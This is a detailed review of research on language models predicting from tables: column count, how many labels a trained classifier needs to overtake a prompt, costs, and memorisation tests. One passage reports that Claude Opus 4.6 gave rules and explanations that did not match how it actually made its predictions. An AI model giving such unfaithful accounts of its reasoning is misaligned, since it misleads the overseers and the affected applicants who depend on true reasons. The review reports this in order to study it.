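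The same researchers had T0 predict, without labelled examples, which people in a US census table earned more than $50,000. They then fitted a logistic regression to its predictions to see which features drove them. The five most important were capital gains and four higher levels of education, and all five were among the top seven in a logistic regression trained on the real labels. But T0 mistakenly gave a master's degree more weight than a doctorate, which had the higher weight in the regression on the real labels.

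Such general knowledge was not always enough. T0's zero-shot AUROC was 0.84 on the income table, but only 0.53 on Credit-g, a table of 1,000 German loan applicants, and 0.54 on a table about heart disease. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that the heart patients were unusual because the table included only people eligible for a heart procedure. The usual warning signs may be less informative among people whom doctors selected for having them. A lender that has already rejected its riskiest applicants could have the same problem.

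### Learning from the rows in the prompt

Labelled examples in the prompt should help with such local patterns, but the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly. Grushina and colleagues found that the first four examples raised the AUROC of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 0.035, while going from 16 to 64 added only 0.021. Garnelo and Czarnecki investigated why in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (August 2026).

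Claude Opus 4.6 received three CSV files containing the features of the training rows, their labels, and the features of the test rows. The columns had numbers instead of names, so Claude had to rely on the values in the rows. It had to label all the test rows in a single response and could not use tools or run code.

The researchers began with 17 real tables and two artificial ones. They dropped four that a separate probe suggested Claude had memorised, and four on which no conventional method did better than always guessing the most common class. One of these last four contained finished tic-tac-toe games, which makes the failure strange because a fixed rule determines the winner from the board. The remaining 11 tables had between 150 and 690 rows and between 4 and 60 columns.

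For each table, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant always predicting the most common class and 1 meant matching the best of eight conventional classifiers, including logistic regression and boosted trees. Claude averaged about 0.42 on the unmodified tables. The researchers then tested five possible reasons for the shortfall, changing one aspect of the data or the prompt at a time.

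Overlap between classes explains little of the gap between Claude and the conventional methods. The researchers tested this by moving all the rows of one class in a straight line away from another, in five steps from heavy overlap to complete separation. By the last step, all the conventional methods did well, but Claude was only about 40% of the way from the accuracy of always predicting the most common class to full accuracy. Claude's scores rose as the classes separated, but with a slope of 0.089, compared with 0.368 for logistic regression.

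The CSV format could also have been a problem, because it places the values of one column far apart in the text. To test whether Claude could still follow a column, the researchers added the correct answer as an extra column in both the training and the test rows. Claude copied it almost perfectly, even in the widest table, with 60 other columns. This shows that Claude can read a column, although copying one is much easier than combining several. A different format might still help Claude combine columns, but format had only small effects in the other studies, so a large improvement is unlikely.

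Rounding every value to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference to Claude or to the conventional classifiers. The length of the decimals could also have been a problem because a number such as 0.48291735 takes up several tokens.

The fourth possible cause was the number of predictions Claude had to make at once. The researchers split each set of test rows into two or four prompts, but the average score went from 0.42 to 0.41 in both cases. The batches still ranged from about seven to about 35 rows, so the experiment didn't cover the lender's usual situation, in which each prompt asks about a single applicant.

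The remaining factor was the number of columns. Deleting columns would also remove information, so the researchers used *random projection*, which replaces the original columns with a chosen number of random mixtures of them. One new column might be 0.3 times age plus 0.8 times income plus 0.1 times missed payments, and so on for the other columns. These mixtures roughly preserve the distances between rows, and therefore much of the information a classifier needs.

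Claude was the only method that got worse as the number of mixtures grew. Its score fell by 0.009 per column (correlation −0.21), while the slopes of the conventional methods ranged from zero to +0.012. At that rate, going from 2 to 34 columns would lower the score by about 0.29. On most tables with 16 or more columns, Claude did no better than always naming the most common class.

The researchers repeated the test on 20 artificial tasks that started with two columns, expanding each to as many as 64. The extra columns were only further mixtures of the same two numbers, so the underlying problem did not become more complex. Claude's performance still fell rapidly, while every conventional method's performance stayed level or improved.

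### What the predictions resemble

Garnelo and Czarnecki also tried to identify Claude's method by comparing its predictions with those of 252 versions of conventional classifiers. On the artificial tasks with two columns, they gave Claude 60 labelled points and asked it to label a grid of 400 others. They did this ten times, with the grid in a different order each time, and took the most frequent answer for each point.

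A Gaussian process, a method in which nearby labelled points have the most influence on a prediction, matched Claude most closely, agreeing on 91.6% of the grid. A method that copies the label of the single nearest point agreed with Claude on 91.0%. For a lender with only two columns of data, this simpler method would predict default if the most similar past borrower had defaulted.

On the 11 main tables, no classifier agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions. The researchers then tested whether Claude uses a standard method but defaults to the most common class more often as the table gets wider. Adding this behaviour to the 30 closest classifiers raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points, so Claude's behaviour on wide tables is still unexplained.

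The drop from 91% to 65% is partly due to a difference in how the researchers collected the answers. On the two-column tasks, they took the most frequent of ten answers, which removed much of the randomness. On the main tables, Claude labelled each set of test rows once, at a temperature of 1. If two such runs agreed on only 75% of rows, for example, even a good description of Claude's method would probably not match a single run on many more rows than that. Several of these tables also had three to eight classes, which leaves more room for disagreement.

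In another experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude for predictions, an explanation and a formula for its rule on the 20 two-column tasks. The explanation did not match the pattern in the data on 14 of them. On four of those 14, the predictions were still mostly right, so Claude cannot have been applying the rule it stated. On the other ten, the predictions were wrong too, so Claude could fail even with only two columns, at least when it also had to produce a formula. A lender who has to give applicants reasons for a rejection should not assume that a language model's explanation describes how it reached its decision.

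### How far the result extends

The experiments are good evidence that this Claude model does poorly at combining many unnamed numeric columns, but they don't show that column count is the main problem in ordinary tables. The correlation between column count and Claude's score is −0.21, so a linear trend accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores. Most of the rest presumably comes from other differences between tables and from chance.

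Random projection mixes the columns as well as changing their number. In a loan table, one column, such as missed payments, may hold much of the useful information. Once it is mixed with age, income and everything else, no single column is especially informative, and none has a meaning that a name could convey. This mixing may partly explain why Claude failed almost completely on most projected tables with 16 or more columns, yet averaged 0.42 across the 11 original tables, more than half of which had at least 22. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, because decision trees also depend on individual columns and did not get worse as the number of mixtures grew.

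The lack of column names also matters. With a real loan application, Claude could use what it has learned about credit to judge which of 60 named columns are relevant. Garnelo and Czarnecki's results are therefore most relevant to tables with uninformative column names, such as sensor readings or anonymised card payments.

Another limit is that the model could not use tools. If the lender let the model run code, the model could fit a logistic regression or boosted trees to the attached files, and the predictions would then come from a trained classifier. The researchers excluded this because they wanted to study the language model itself. They also cut off each request after 60 seconds, which left little time for long reasoning.

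Language models can combine many columns after fine-tuning, so the weakness seems to lie in learning from a prompt. Dinh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, which reached 99% accuracy on a 64-column table of handwritten digits and 95% on a 57-column table of emails, although the columns had names like "x1" and "x2". Both tables are old and public, so GPT-3 might have seen them before, but XGBoost did about equally well on them, so GPT-3 could plausibly have reached these scores without memorisation.

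There is little evidence from other models so far. Garnelo and Czarnecki repeated only the two-column comparison with a second model, Qwen3-235B, and its closest matches were also distance-based methods. In *TabICLv2*, Claude Opus 4.6 was competitive on nine small tables with eight labelled examples, but fell behind the tabular foundation model with 16 or more. This confirms that it makes poor use of additional rows, but doesn't show that the number of columns is the cause. The 2026 review *The Illusion of Replacement* cites earlier findings that language models get worse at learning statistical patterns from a prompt as the number of dimensions grows. Grushina and colleagues likewise found that zero-shot scores on artificial tables fell towards chance above a certain level of complexity. Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and researchers would need to repeat the full set of experiments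 on newer models before treating the result as a general limit.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also have an interest in the outcome. Their paper recommends tabular foundation models over prompting, and they developed one, Nexus. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, the company behind it. But the main interventions are simple, and other researchers could repeat them at modest expense. Input tokens cost about $940, according to the paper's breakdown.

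A large table would cost much more. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that 100,000 rows with 20 numeric columns, or 2 million values, would take up about 16 million tokens at eight tokens per value, far more than the roughly one million that Claude could accept in a single prompt. Even without that limit, one attempt would cost $80 at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $5 per million input tokens, and a test with 25 train-test splits would cost about $2,000. At the same rate, the lender's 1,000 past loans would take up 160,000 tokens if they had 20 numeric columns. They would fit into one prompt, but sending them again with each new application would cost about 80 cents per applicant.

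## How many labelled examples a trained model needs to win

Training a classifier on labelled examples costs a lender far less than putting them in a language model's prompt, because the lender processes them once instead of sending them again with every application. But a classifier trained on very few examples predicts badly, and a language model may do better until the lender has more. The *crossover* is the number of labelled examples at which the trained classifier starts to predict better than the prompted language model.

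Ding calculates it from two lines on a graph of error against the number of labelled examples, N. One line is the classifier's *learning curve*, which often has roughly this shape:

error(N) = aN^(−b) + c

The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited data, a sets how far above that floor the error starts, and b sets how quickly it falls. The other line is flat, because the error e of a language model with a fixed prompt doesn't change as the lender collects more labels. The lines meet where aN^(−b) = e − c, which gives

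N* = (a / (e − c))^(1/b)

Suppose the error is 1 − AUROC, and the lender's classifier has a = 1.2, b = 0.5 and c = 0.10, so its AUROC approaches 0.90 as the number of labelled loans grows. The language model has an AUROC of 0.80, so e = 0.20. The crossover is at (1.2 / 0.10)² = 144 loans. With 100 loans the classifier's error is 0.22, slightly worse than the language model's, and with 200 it is 0.185, slightly better.

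The result is very sensitive to the gap between e and c:

| Change to the example | e − c | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 144 |
| The language model's AUROC rises to 0.85 | 0.05 | 576 |
| The classifier's best possible AUROC falls to 0.85 | 0.05 | 576 |
| The classifier learns more slowly (b = 0.4) | 0.10 | 499 |
| The language model's AUROC rises to 0.90 | 0 | never |

A late crossover does not by itself show that a language model is good, because a worse classifier can delay the crossover as much as a better language model can.

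The flat line also leaves out the option of putting labelled examples in the prompt. A lender with 50 labelled loans could include some of them, which would probably lower the language model's error. A classifier usually needs more labels to overtake a language model given the same labels than to overtake a zero-shot prompt, and studies differ in which comparison they report.

### Ding's classroom study

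Ding ran this comparison in a graduate course. Each of 126 students tested GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini on three of 18 business tables, which had between 303 and 53,940 rows. Ten tables had a class to predict, such as credit card default, and eight had a number, such as a house price. The eight settings per table combined two models, two ways of writing the row, and either zero or five labelled examples. Between 16 and 29 students ran each combination of table and setting.

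The learning curves came from a companion study in which 127 students trained boosted trees, random forests, linear models and other conventional methods on the same tables. Of the 80 curves, 70 fitted the formula well enough to use. Ding compared each with the best of the eight prompt settings for that table, an "oracle" choice that favours the language model.

The trained model beat the language model within the available labels in 86% of these 70 cases, with a 95% interval from 76% to 94%. In 40% of cases it was already ahead at the smallest training size. When it overtook the language model between the smallest and largest sizes, it needed a median of 5.9% of the training set. Most of the cases where it did not catch up involved methods poorly suited to the table, such as Lasso, a type of linear regression. Boosted trees overtook the language model on every table except an artificial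 one about employees leaving their jobs, where they would have needed about 1.7 times the available rows.

The 5.9% figure is hard to apply elsewhere because the number of loans a classifier needs depends on the problem, not on how many loans were collected. With 80% of the rows used for training, 5.9% would be about 14 rows on the smallest table and 2,500 on the largest. Ding's advice to collect a few hundred labels and train boosted trees is more useful to the lender than the percentage.

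The small test sets don't seem to have caused the result. When Ding rescored the best prompt for each table on up to 2,500 test rows instead of 100, the trained models still beat it with the labelled examples available in 94% of cases.

Asking the language models for a class instead of a probability is a more serious problem. On ten tables, Ding also tried a zero-shot prompt that asked for a probability, and AUROC rose by a median of 0.04. Ding considers the effect on the crossover small, but in the lender's example, a rise of 0.04 would move it from 144 loans to 400. That would matter to a lender with 200 loans, but hardly at all for a table with 40,000 rows, where training would still win long before all the labels were used.

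Students who followed the same instructions also got different error rates for the same table and setting, typically varying by about 15% around the average. In the lender's example, the crossover would be 294 loans if the language model's error were 0.17 and 85 loans if it were 0.23, so a crossover that one team measures once is only a rough guide.

### Examples in the prompt are not training data

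Thirty of the students also tried prompts with 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 labelled examples. If a language model learned from examples the way a classifier does, its error should have followed a similar power law. Ding fitted one to each of the 90 resulting curves and found a good fit (R² above 0.8) for only 10% of them. The median exponent was 0.019, against roughly 0.5 for the trained models. Doubling the number of examples removes 29% of the error above the floor when the exponent is 0.5, but only 1.3% when it is 0.019.

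The first five examples reduced error by a median of 0.044 on the classification tables and 0.105 on the others. Ding did not check whether every student had shown the numeric answers in their original units, so mistakes in the prompts may explain some of the flat curves. For classification, however, the pattern agrees with the quickly shrinking gains that Grushina and colleagues measured.

Ding also tested what information in the rows the language models were using. On six tables, Ding replaced every number with its decile and a readable label, so that an income might become 2 on a scale from 0 (low) to 9 (high). The language model's performance fell to about chance on the tables where it had previously been better. When a logistic regression was trained on the same deciles, its AUROC fell by at most 0.09, so the deciles still contained most of the useful information. Hiding the column names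 had weaker and less consistent effects.

One plausible explanation is that people mostly write about credit and health in ordinary units. An income of $24,000 means much the same in any table, while the income range of the third-lowest tenth depends on who else applied. The required answer format may also have exaggerated the drop. If lower confidence led the model to answer "no" for every row, its AUROC would be 0.5 even if it could still have ranked the applicants reasonably well.

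Prompting cost little at this scale. The prompts cost about $0.00005 per row with nano and $0.0002 with mini, and the most accurate setting, mini with five examples, cost about $0.0003. At that setting, the lender would pay 31 cents for 1,000 applicants and a card network would pay $3,100 for ten million payments. A trained model would cost almost nothing per prediction.

The main limitation is that Ding studied small, cheap models. Eleven students also tried the full GPT-4.1, which beat the two smaller versions in roughly 85% to 90% of comparisons. Since a better language model has a lower e, a trained model probably needs more labelled examples to beat a stronger one than Ding found.

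### How a weak baseline delays the crossover

Some early evidence for language models came from comparisons with classifiers that had learned nothing. Hegselmann and colleagues compared their fine-tuned T0 model with LightGBM, which had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 on six tables with 4, 8, 16 and 32 labelled examples. Huertas (2024), in *Gradient Boosting Trees and Large Language Models for Tabular Data Few-Shot Learning*, traced this to a single default setting.

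By default, LightGBM requires at least 20 rows on each side of a split. A set of 32 loans can't be split this way, so every tree keeps all the loans in one group and every applicant gets the same score.

Huertas reduced the minimum to one row. To limit the resulting risk of overfitting, the new settings allowed only four groups per tree, chose split thresholds partly at random and gave each tree half of the columns. Huertas used the same settings for every table, without tuning. These are the average AUROCs over the six tables, calculated from the results that Huertas lists:

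| Labelled examples | LightGBM, as first tested | LightGBM, new settings | First TabPFN | Fine-tuned T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.645 | 0.678 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.673 | 0.692 | 0.710 |
| 16 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| 32 | 0.500 | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.738 |
| 64 | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.758 |

The original LightGBM didn't draw level with T0 until 64 examples. With the new settings it was ahead at 32, but its lead of 0.007 over six tables is too small to locate the crossover precisely. T0 was clearly ahead with four or eight examples. Part of that advantage comes from the US income table, where T0 scored 0.84 however many labels it had. Huertas suggests checking for memorisation there, but leaving the table out still puts the crossover between 16 and 32 examples.

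Huertas reports a 290% improvement in LightGBM, measured only on the part of AUROC above 0.5. LightGBM's average AUROC over all five sample sizes rose from 0.55 to 0.70.

Near-chance baselines have appeared since then. Jayawardhana and colleagues trained LightGBM on ten rows of a table about abalone and got an AUROC of 0.505, against 0.753 for the language model Flan-T5-XXL. Ten rows may have been too few, but LightGBM would also score about 0.5 if it could not split the data. A reader can check for this by looking for values near 0.50 in the baseline's column.

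A simple classifier may be enough when there are very few labels. *Marginal Response Surface Elicitation for Zero-Label Tabular Learning* (2026) found that letting a model use interactions between features made almost no difference on average with 4 to 16 training rows. If the rows are loans, for example, a classifier trained on so few can learn at most roughly how each column relates to default. A language model has probably already learned that missed payments are a sign of default risk, so its advantage is largest at this stage. With more labels, the classifier can measure how much each warning sign matters for a particular lender, and eventually how the signs combine.

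### How many labels a zero-shot prompt is worth

A stronger baseline gives a better estimate of that early advantage. Grushina and colleagues built a benchmark called TabLens, with 99 datasets, and compared five language models with TabPFN-3 Plus, a tabular foundation model. On its 24 established real tables, average AUROC changed as follows for the two language models that scored highest without examples:

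| Labelled examples | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B | TabPFN-3 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.725 | 0.733 | – |
| 4 | 0.763 | 0.754 | 0.696 |
| 8 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| 16 | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.772 |
| 32 | 0.786 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| 64 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.845 |

Without any labels, both language models did about as well as TabPFN-3 Plus did with between 8 and 16 labels. When the language models also received the labels, TabPFN-3 Plus caught up with them at about 20. By 64 labels, TabPFN-3 Plus had a clear lead, and its score was still rising.

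Grushina and colleagues estimate that a zero-shot prompt matches a classifier given up to about 16 labels, but the scores in their paper's text differ slightly from those in its results tables. Across all 32 real datasets, including eight published after October 2024, TabPFN-3 Plus with 16 labels has an AUROC of 0.753 in the text and 0.732 in the tables. GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot AUROC is 0.712 in the text and 0.722 in the tables. The language model is therefore behind by 0.04 according to the text, or 0.01 according to the tables. The estimate of about 16 labels is fair for the smaller gap and a little generous to the prompt for the larger one.

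The equivalence also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini with no labelled examples beat TabPFN-3 Plus with four only when the prompt included both the real column names and a task description. The same was true of Qwen3-14B. A lender whose columns have names like V17 would therefore do better to label four loans and use TabPFN-3 Plus than to rely on either language model's zero-shot answers.

Partial information could hurt performance once the prompt contained many examples. With 64 examples, GPT-4o-mini did better with neither names nor description than with only one of the two. Grushina and colleagues suggest that partial information interferes with what the model learns from the examples.

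### The complexity threshold

Grushina and colleagues also tried to predict whether a table suits zero-shot prompting from its *intrinsic dimensionality*, roughly the number of independent ways in which its rows vary. Two columns that always rise and fall together, such as monthly and yearly income, count as one. The lender can estimate intrinsic dimensionality from the features, without labels or a language model.

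The researchers tested this on 35 artificial tables, in which a random neural network determined the labels. The tables had 5 to 50 columns with placeholder names, and no task description. GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot AUROC was 0.608 at an intrinsic dimensionality of about 5, 0.596 at 9 and 0.526 at 32. Qwen3-14B scored 0.602, 0.561 and 0.516 at the same three levels. They concluded that zero-shot prompting is most promising when intrinsic dimensionality is below about 9, and that collecting labels is better above that level.

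This threshold has a problem. These prompts don't show which rows are positive, so a zero-shot model should average an AUROC of 0.5 on every kind of table, however simple. The higher scores could come from the researchers reversing any AUROC below 0.5.

The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that the true labels and the model's yes-or-no answers each depend on an arbitrary weighted sum of the columns. Two such sums are more likely to agree or disagree strongly when there are few columns. After the adjustment, the average AUROC would be about 0.63 with 5 columns, 0.59 with 10 and 0.54 with 50. The tables with these column counts have dimensionalities of about 5, 9 and 32, and their reported scores are close to these estimates. The apparent advantage on simple tables may therefore come mostly from the scoring.

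The few-shot results on the same tables are more informative, because the examples do contain information about the labels. With 16 examples, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.708 on the simplest tables and 0.578 at the next level, while Qwen3-14B reached 0.748 and 0.579. Sixteen examples were enough to learn a simple rule from five columns but helped little with anything harder. Neither result shows how well a model would do on a complex table with meaningful names, where it could use prior knowledge of the subject, so a dimensionality above 9 is not enough reason for a lender to rule out prompting.

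### Tables with free text

A loan officer's note can contain information that is hard to put into columns, such as the reason for a missed payment. Grushina and colleagues tested eight tables with free text, including wine reviews, job advertisements and medical abstracts. They ran each model on the whole table, on the text alone and on the other columns alone. These are the average AUROCs:

| Columns used | GPT-4o-mini, no labels | TabPFN-3 Plus, 16 labels |
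|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.687 | 0.539 |
| Other columns only | 0.640 | 0.661 |
| All columns | 0.677 | 0.719 |

The language model was much better at using the text. On datasets with free-text columns, zero-shot language models beat TabPFN-3 Plus with 16 labels only when the models were given the text alone. On the complete tables, TabPFN-3 Plus was ahead on average. The paper's abstract reports the language models' win without limiting it to text alone.

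That lead comes from one table. On student feedback about online teaching, TabPFN-3 Plus scored 0.997 with all the columns but about 0.50 with either the text or the other columns alone. This jump is suspicious, and only the full version may have included a column that reveals the answer. On the other seven tables, the paper's per-table results average 0.697 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.695 for TabPFN-3 Plus, so a zero-shot prompt was worth about 16 labelled examples there too.

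Results varied widely within this group. GPT-4o-mini did far better than TabPFN-3 Plus on medical abstracts (0.886 against 0.677), where the task was to recognise a topic, but far worse at detecting fake job advertisements (0.623 against 0.895), even though it could read the full advertisements. Free text gives a language model the biggest advantage when the text more or less contains the answer.

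### Why the reported crossovers differ

The language model that kept its lead up to the most training rows did so on a table that suits it unusually well. *テーブルデータを分析対象とするデータ分析コンペティションにおける LLMsの性能調査* (高野, 2026), a Japanese conference paper, predicted the worldwide sales of video games from five columns: platform, publisher, developer, age rating and genre. It compared XGBoost with a small version of Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same rows. Gemma did better with up to 1,671 training rows, but XGBoost was ahead at the next size tested, about 4,200.

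The language model's use of real names explains much of this result. When 高野 replaced every name, such as a publisher or platform, with a number, the language model did much worse and did not improve with more rows. With real names, it could use information from pretraining about a publisher that appeared only in the test rows, while XGBoost had no information about that publisher. 高野 also left numeric features out of the table because language models handle them much worse than boosted trees do.

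The following crossovers are not directly comparable, but they show how much depends on the opponent and the table:

| Source | Language model | Trained or tabular model | Crossover in labelled rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann and colleagues | T0, fine-tuned | LightGBM that could not split small samples | about 64 |
| Huertas | T0, fine-tuned | LightGBM with new settings | 16 to 32 |
| Grushina and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B, no examples | TabPFN-3 Plus | 8 to 16 |
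| Grushina and colleagues | The same models, with examples | TabPFN-3 Plus | about 20 |
| *TabICLv2* | Claude Opus 4.6, with examples | TabICLv2 | 8 to 16 |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 nano and mini, best prompt | Six conventional methods | median of 5.9% of the training set |
| 高野 | Gemma 2, fine-tuned | XGBoost | 1,671 to about 4,200 |

For ordinary tables with named columns, most of the estimates put the number of labelled rows a trained model needs between about 8 and 64. Two other results fit this range. *TabXLLM* (2025) estimates that XGBoost needs 26 labelled rows to match the paper's specially trained language model when that model is given no labelled rows. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) found that conventional models and TabPFN-3.5 matched or beat every prompted model, including GPT-6 Luna, with about 64 or more labelled rows.

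Stronger language models should raise the number of labelled examples a trained model needs to win, while better tabular models lower it. TabPFN-3 Plus, for example, is no longer the strongest tabular model, since *TabPFN-3.5* ranks its own model well above TabPFN-3. The choice of tables matters at least as much. *TabGemma* (2025) reports that a language model with further training on tables was clearly ahead on classification at the smaller sample sizes in a test that started at 128 rows, and suggests that world knowledge helps most on tables rich in meaning.

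There is less evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the payment company Visa, tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon and several older models on 10,000 private card transactions, without giving them labelled examples. One transaction in ten was positive. PR-AUC improved from one generation of models to the next, and GPT-6 Astra did best. Its average score was 0.26 for positive transactions and 0.09 for negative ones.

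However, none of the language models caught any positive cases at the low false-positive rate that Visa uses. The task was also hard for conventional methods. On a larger test set, XGBoost caught only 6.5% of positive cases after training on a vast number of transactions, while Visa's production model caught 37.5%. Dou and colleagues did not vary the number of labels, so their experiment can't show where the crossover is. It does suggest that e is falling with each generation, which by the formula would move the crossover to a larger number of labels if the trained models stayed the same.

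Another reason to expect a later crossover for the lender is that only 5% of its loans default. In the typical established table in TabLens, about a third of the rows are positive, so 20 representative labels would include about seven positives. The lender would need about 140 loans to have seven defaults. This conversion is rough because repaid loans are informative too, but it means a new lender with 100 loans and five defaults could still do better by prompting. With 1,000 loans and 50 defaults, a trained classifier or a tabular foundation model is the better choice unless much of the useful information is in names or free text.

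## Memorised datasets and tests on data the model has not seen

Most of the tables behind these crossover estimates are public, and some are decades old. Each is usually a text file with one case per line and the answer in one of the columns. Copies appear in code repositories, tutorials and course notes, the kind of text developers use to train language models. During training, a model learns to predict each next token, including the answers, so it can complete lines from memory if they occur often enough.

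Memorising test data, known as *contamination*, raises the language model's score but not the trained classifier's. Suppose a language model has memorised the outcomes of 30% of the test loans and gets 80% of the others right. Its accuracy is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80, or 86%. A trained classifier with 84% accuracy seems worse, but it would be four points more accurate on the lender's own applicants, whose outcomes nobody has published. Developers rarely release their training text, so researchers usually have to infer contamination from a model's answers.

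### Asking a model to complete the file

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 part of a table's file and asked for the missing text. In four separate tests, they asked for the rows after the opening lines, the row after a passage from a random place in the file, a single distinctive value such as a passenger's name, and the first token of the next row. An exact completion is strong evidence of memorisation, because one person's measurements can't be worked out from other people's rows. The model may also have memorised rows that it doesn't reproduce when prompted, so a failure is only weak evidence against memorisation.

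Both models could continue the opening rows of all six well-known tables. GPT-4 could also complete rows from random places in four of them: Titanic, Diabetes, Wine and Iris. It could not do this for Adult (US census data on incomes) or for a table of California house prices. The tests found no memorised rows in five newer or less accessible tables.

Bordt and colleagues then measured how much memorisation affects predictions. They put 20 labelled examples in the prompt and presented each table in four formats. The "perturbed" format changed a few unimportant digits and obscured names and ID numbers. The "reworded" format also renamed the columns, rounded the numbers and left out the name of the dataset. The last format removed all meaning by numbering the columns and rescaling the values. These are GPT-4's accuracies:

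| Table | Original | Perturbed | Reworded | No meaning | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Adult | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wine | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Iris | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

GPT-4's average fell from 89% on the original tables to 83% on the reworded ones. On the newer tables, rewording made no significant difference. The paper's text reports that GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of the five original tables, but in these figures it did so on only two, Titanic and Iris. After rewording, it was ahead only on Titanic, by one point.

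Titanic accounts for much of the drop. Without it, the average drop is 4 points instead of 6. The table is unusual because its passengers were real people, and many other sources discuss who survived. Obscuring the names would remove that information too.

A forecasting test gives stronger evidence of memorisation. GPT-4 received the value of the NASDAQ share index on 20 consecutive days and had to predict the next. Its typical error for days in 2020 was 0.07%, which is lower than any forecasting method could achieve. For days in 2022, after its training data ended, its error was 1.30%, slightly worse than the 1.20% from repeating the previous day's value.

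### Old tables against new ones

Sanatizadeh and colleagues tested whether prompting loses its advantage on tables published after a model's training data ended. They built a system of GPT-4o agents with separate prompts for describing the columns, suggesting useful combinations of them, finding similar past rows and making the prediction. They compared it with AutoGluon, H2O and MLJAR, which automatically train many conventional models and combine them. The table compares AutoGluon with the version of the agent system that used retrieved examples. The researchers repeated runs only for the new tables, so the last column shows averages over five runs.

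| Table | Age | AutoGluon, AUROC | Agents, main run | Agents, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | old | 0.897 | 0.944 | – |
| Titanic | old | 0.836 | 0.831 | – |
| Breast cancer | old | 0.999 | 0.998 | – |
| Diabetes | old | 0.837 | 0.863 | – |
| Adult | old | 0.909 | 0.939 | – |
| Student depression | new | 0.912 | 0.842 | 0.827 |
| Postpartum depression | new | 0.997 | 0.809 | 0.886 |
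| Employee satisfaction | new | 0.946 | 0.912 | 0.898 |
| AI tools and grades | new | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.523 |
| Rental prices | new | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| Intensive care admission | new | 0.915 | 0.731 | 0.720 |

No method could predict how AI tools affected students' grades, so that table is uninformative. On the other five new tables, AutoGluon averaged 0.953, up from 0.896 on the old tables, while the agents' average fell from 0.915 to 0.855. If the new tables were simply harder, AutoGluon's average should have fallen too. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would new tables on which general knowledge is less useful.

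The postpartum depression dataset, which has the largest gap, looks like such a case. In the main run, the agents' log loss was 0.621, against 0.095 for AutoGluon. Predicting the base rate of 65% for every woman would score 0.647, only slightly worse than the agents. Without examples, the agents' AUROC was only 0.53. General knowledge about depression barely helped with this dataset, where the task was to predict whether a new mother felt anxious.

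Labelled rows helped a great deal, perhaps because many rows are duplicates. Nine of the 11 features are categories, so many of the 1,491 women probably gave identical answers, and a trained model can reuse the outcome of an identical training row. AutoGluon's AUROC rose from 0.94 with a fifth of the training rows to 0.997 with all of them, which fits this explanation. The table may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Sanatizadeh and colleagues state that all six new tables appeared after September 2024, but their reference list dates this one and the student depression table to 2023.

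One result on Adult, an old dataset, may be an error, though it looks like memorisation. The agents reached 96% accuracy with a few randomly chosen examples, while AutoGluon reached 84% after training on the whole training set. Memorised labels should have helped whatever examples the prompt contained, yet accuracy was 79% with no examples and 86% with retrieved ones. Test labels leaking into the prompt would explain the jump at least as well. The paper also contains copying mistakes. For example, its summary table lists the same accuracy and log loss for AutoGluon on intensive care as on student depression.

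### Majority answers and hard cases

The agents also strongly favoured the more common class. In the intensive care table, they predicted admission for all 45 patients who were admitted, but also for 23 of the 32 who were not. On postpartum depression, they correctly classified 99% of the positive cases and 32% of the negative ones.

Much of this skew probably comes from the threshold. Sanatizadeh and colleagues used 50% for the trained models but a "best" threshold for the agents, apparently the one with the highest F1 score. When positive cases are the majority, flagging almost everyone can maximise F1. The agents' threshold was 21% for intensive care and 11% for postpartum depression. In the five repeated runs on postpartum depression, it averaged 59%, and the agents correctly classified 72% of the negative cases.

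The researchers also gave each row a difficulty score, based for example on how many nearby rows belong to another class. They correlated this score with the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. A strong negative correlation means that the model tends to assign lower probability to the correct answer on harder rows. On the student depression data, the correlation was −0.85 for AutoGluon and −0.57 for the agents with ten retrieved examples. The agents' correlation was weaker than AutoGluon's on four of the six new tables and stronger on two.

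This comparison is unfair to the agents. The paper's standard deviations match those produced by scoring each agent prediction as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while AutoGluon's scores are real probabilities. Reducing probabilities to right or wrong usually weakens a correlation, so the results don't establish that the agents were overconfident on hard rows.

Comparing the agents' results on the old and new tables is more informative. Their average correlation was −0.55 on the new tables but only −0.32 on the old ones, so difficulty mattered less on the tables they might have memorised. AutoGluon's correlation was slightly stronger on the old tables (−0.71) than on the new ones (−0.62). The agents' weaker correlation on the old tables is some evidence of recall, because a memorised answer is as easy to give for a hard row as for an easy one.

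### Hiding one class from the prompt

Garnelo and Czarnecki used a different test to decide which tables to drop before their experiments on columns. They removed every row of one class from the training rows in the prompt, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to label the removed rows. A conventional classifier would get all of those rows wrong because it can only predict classes in its training data. Claude named the missing class almost every time on the breast cancer and iris tables, and often on wine and banknotes. They concluded that Claude had memorised all four tables.

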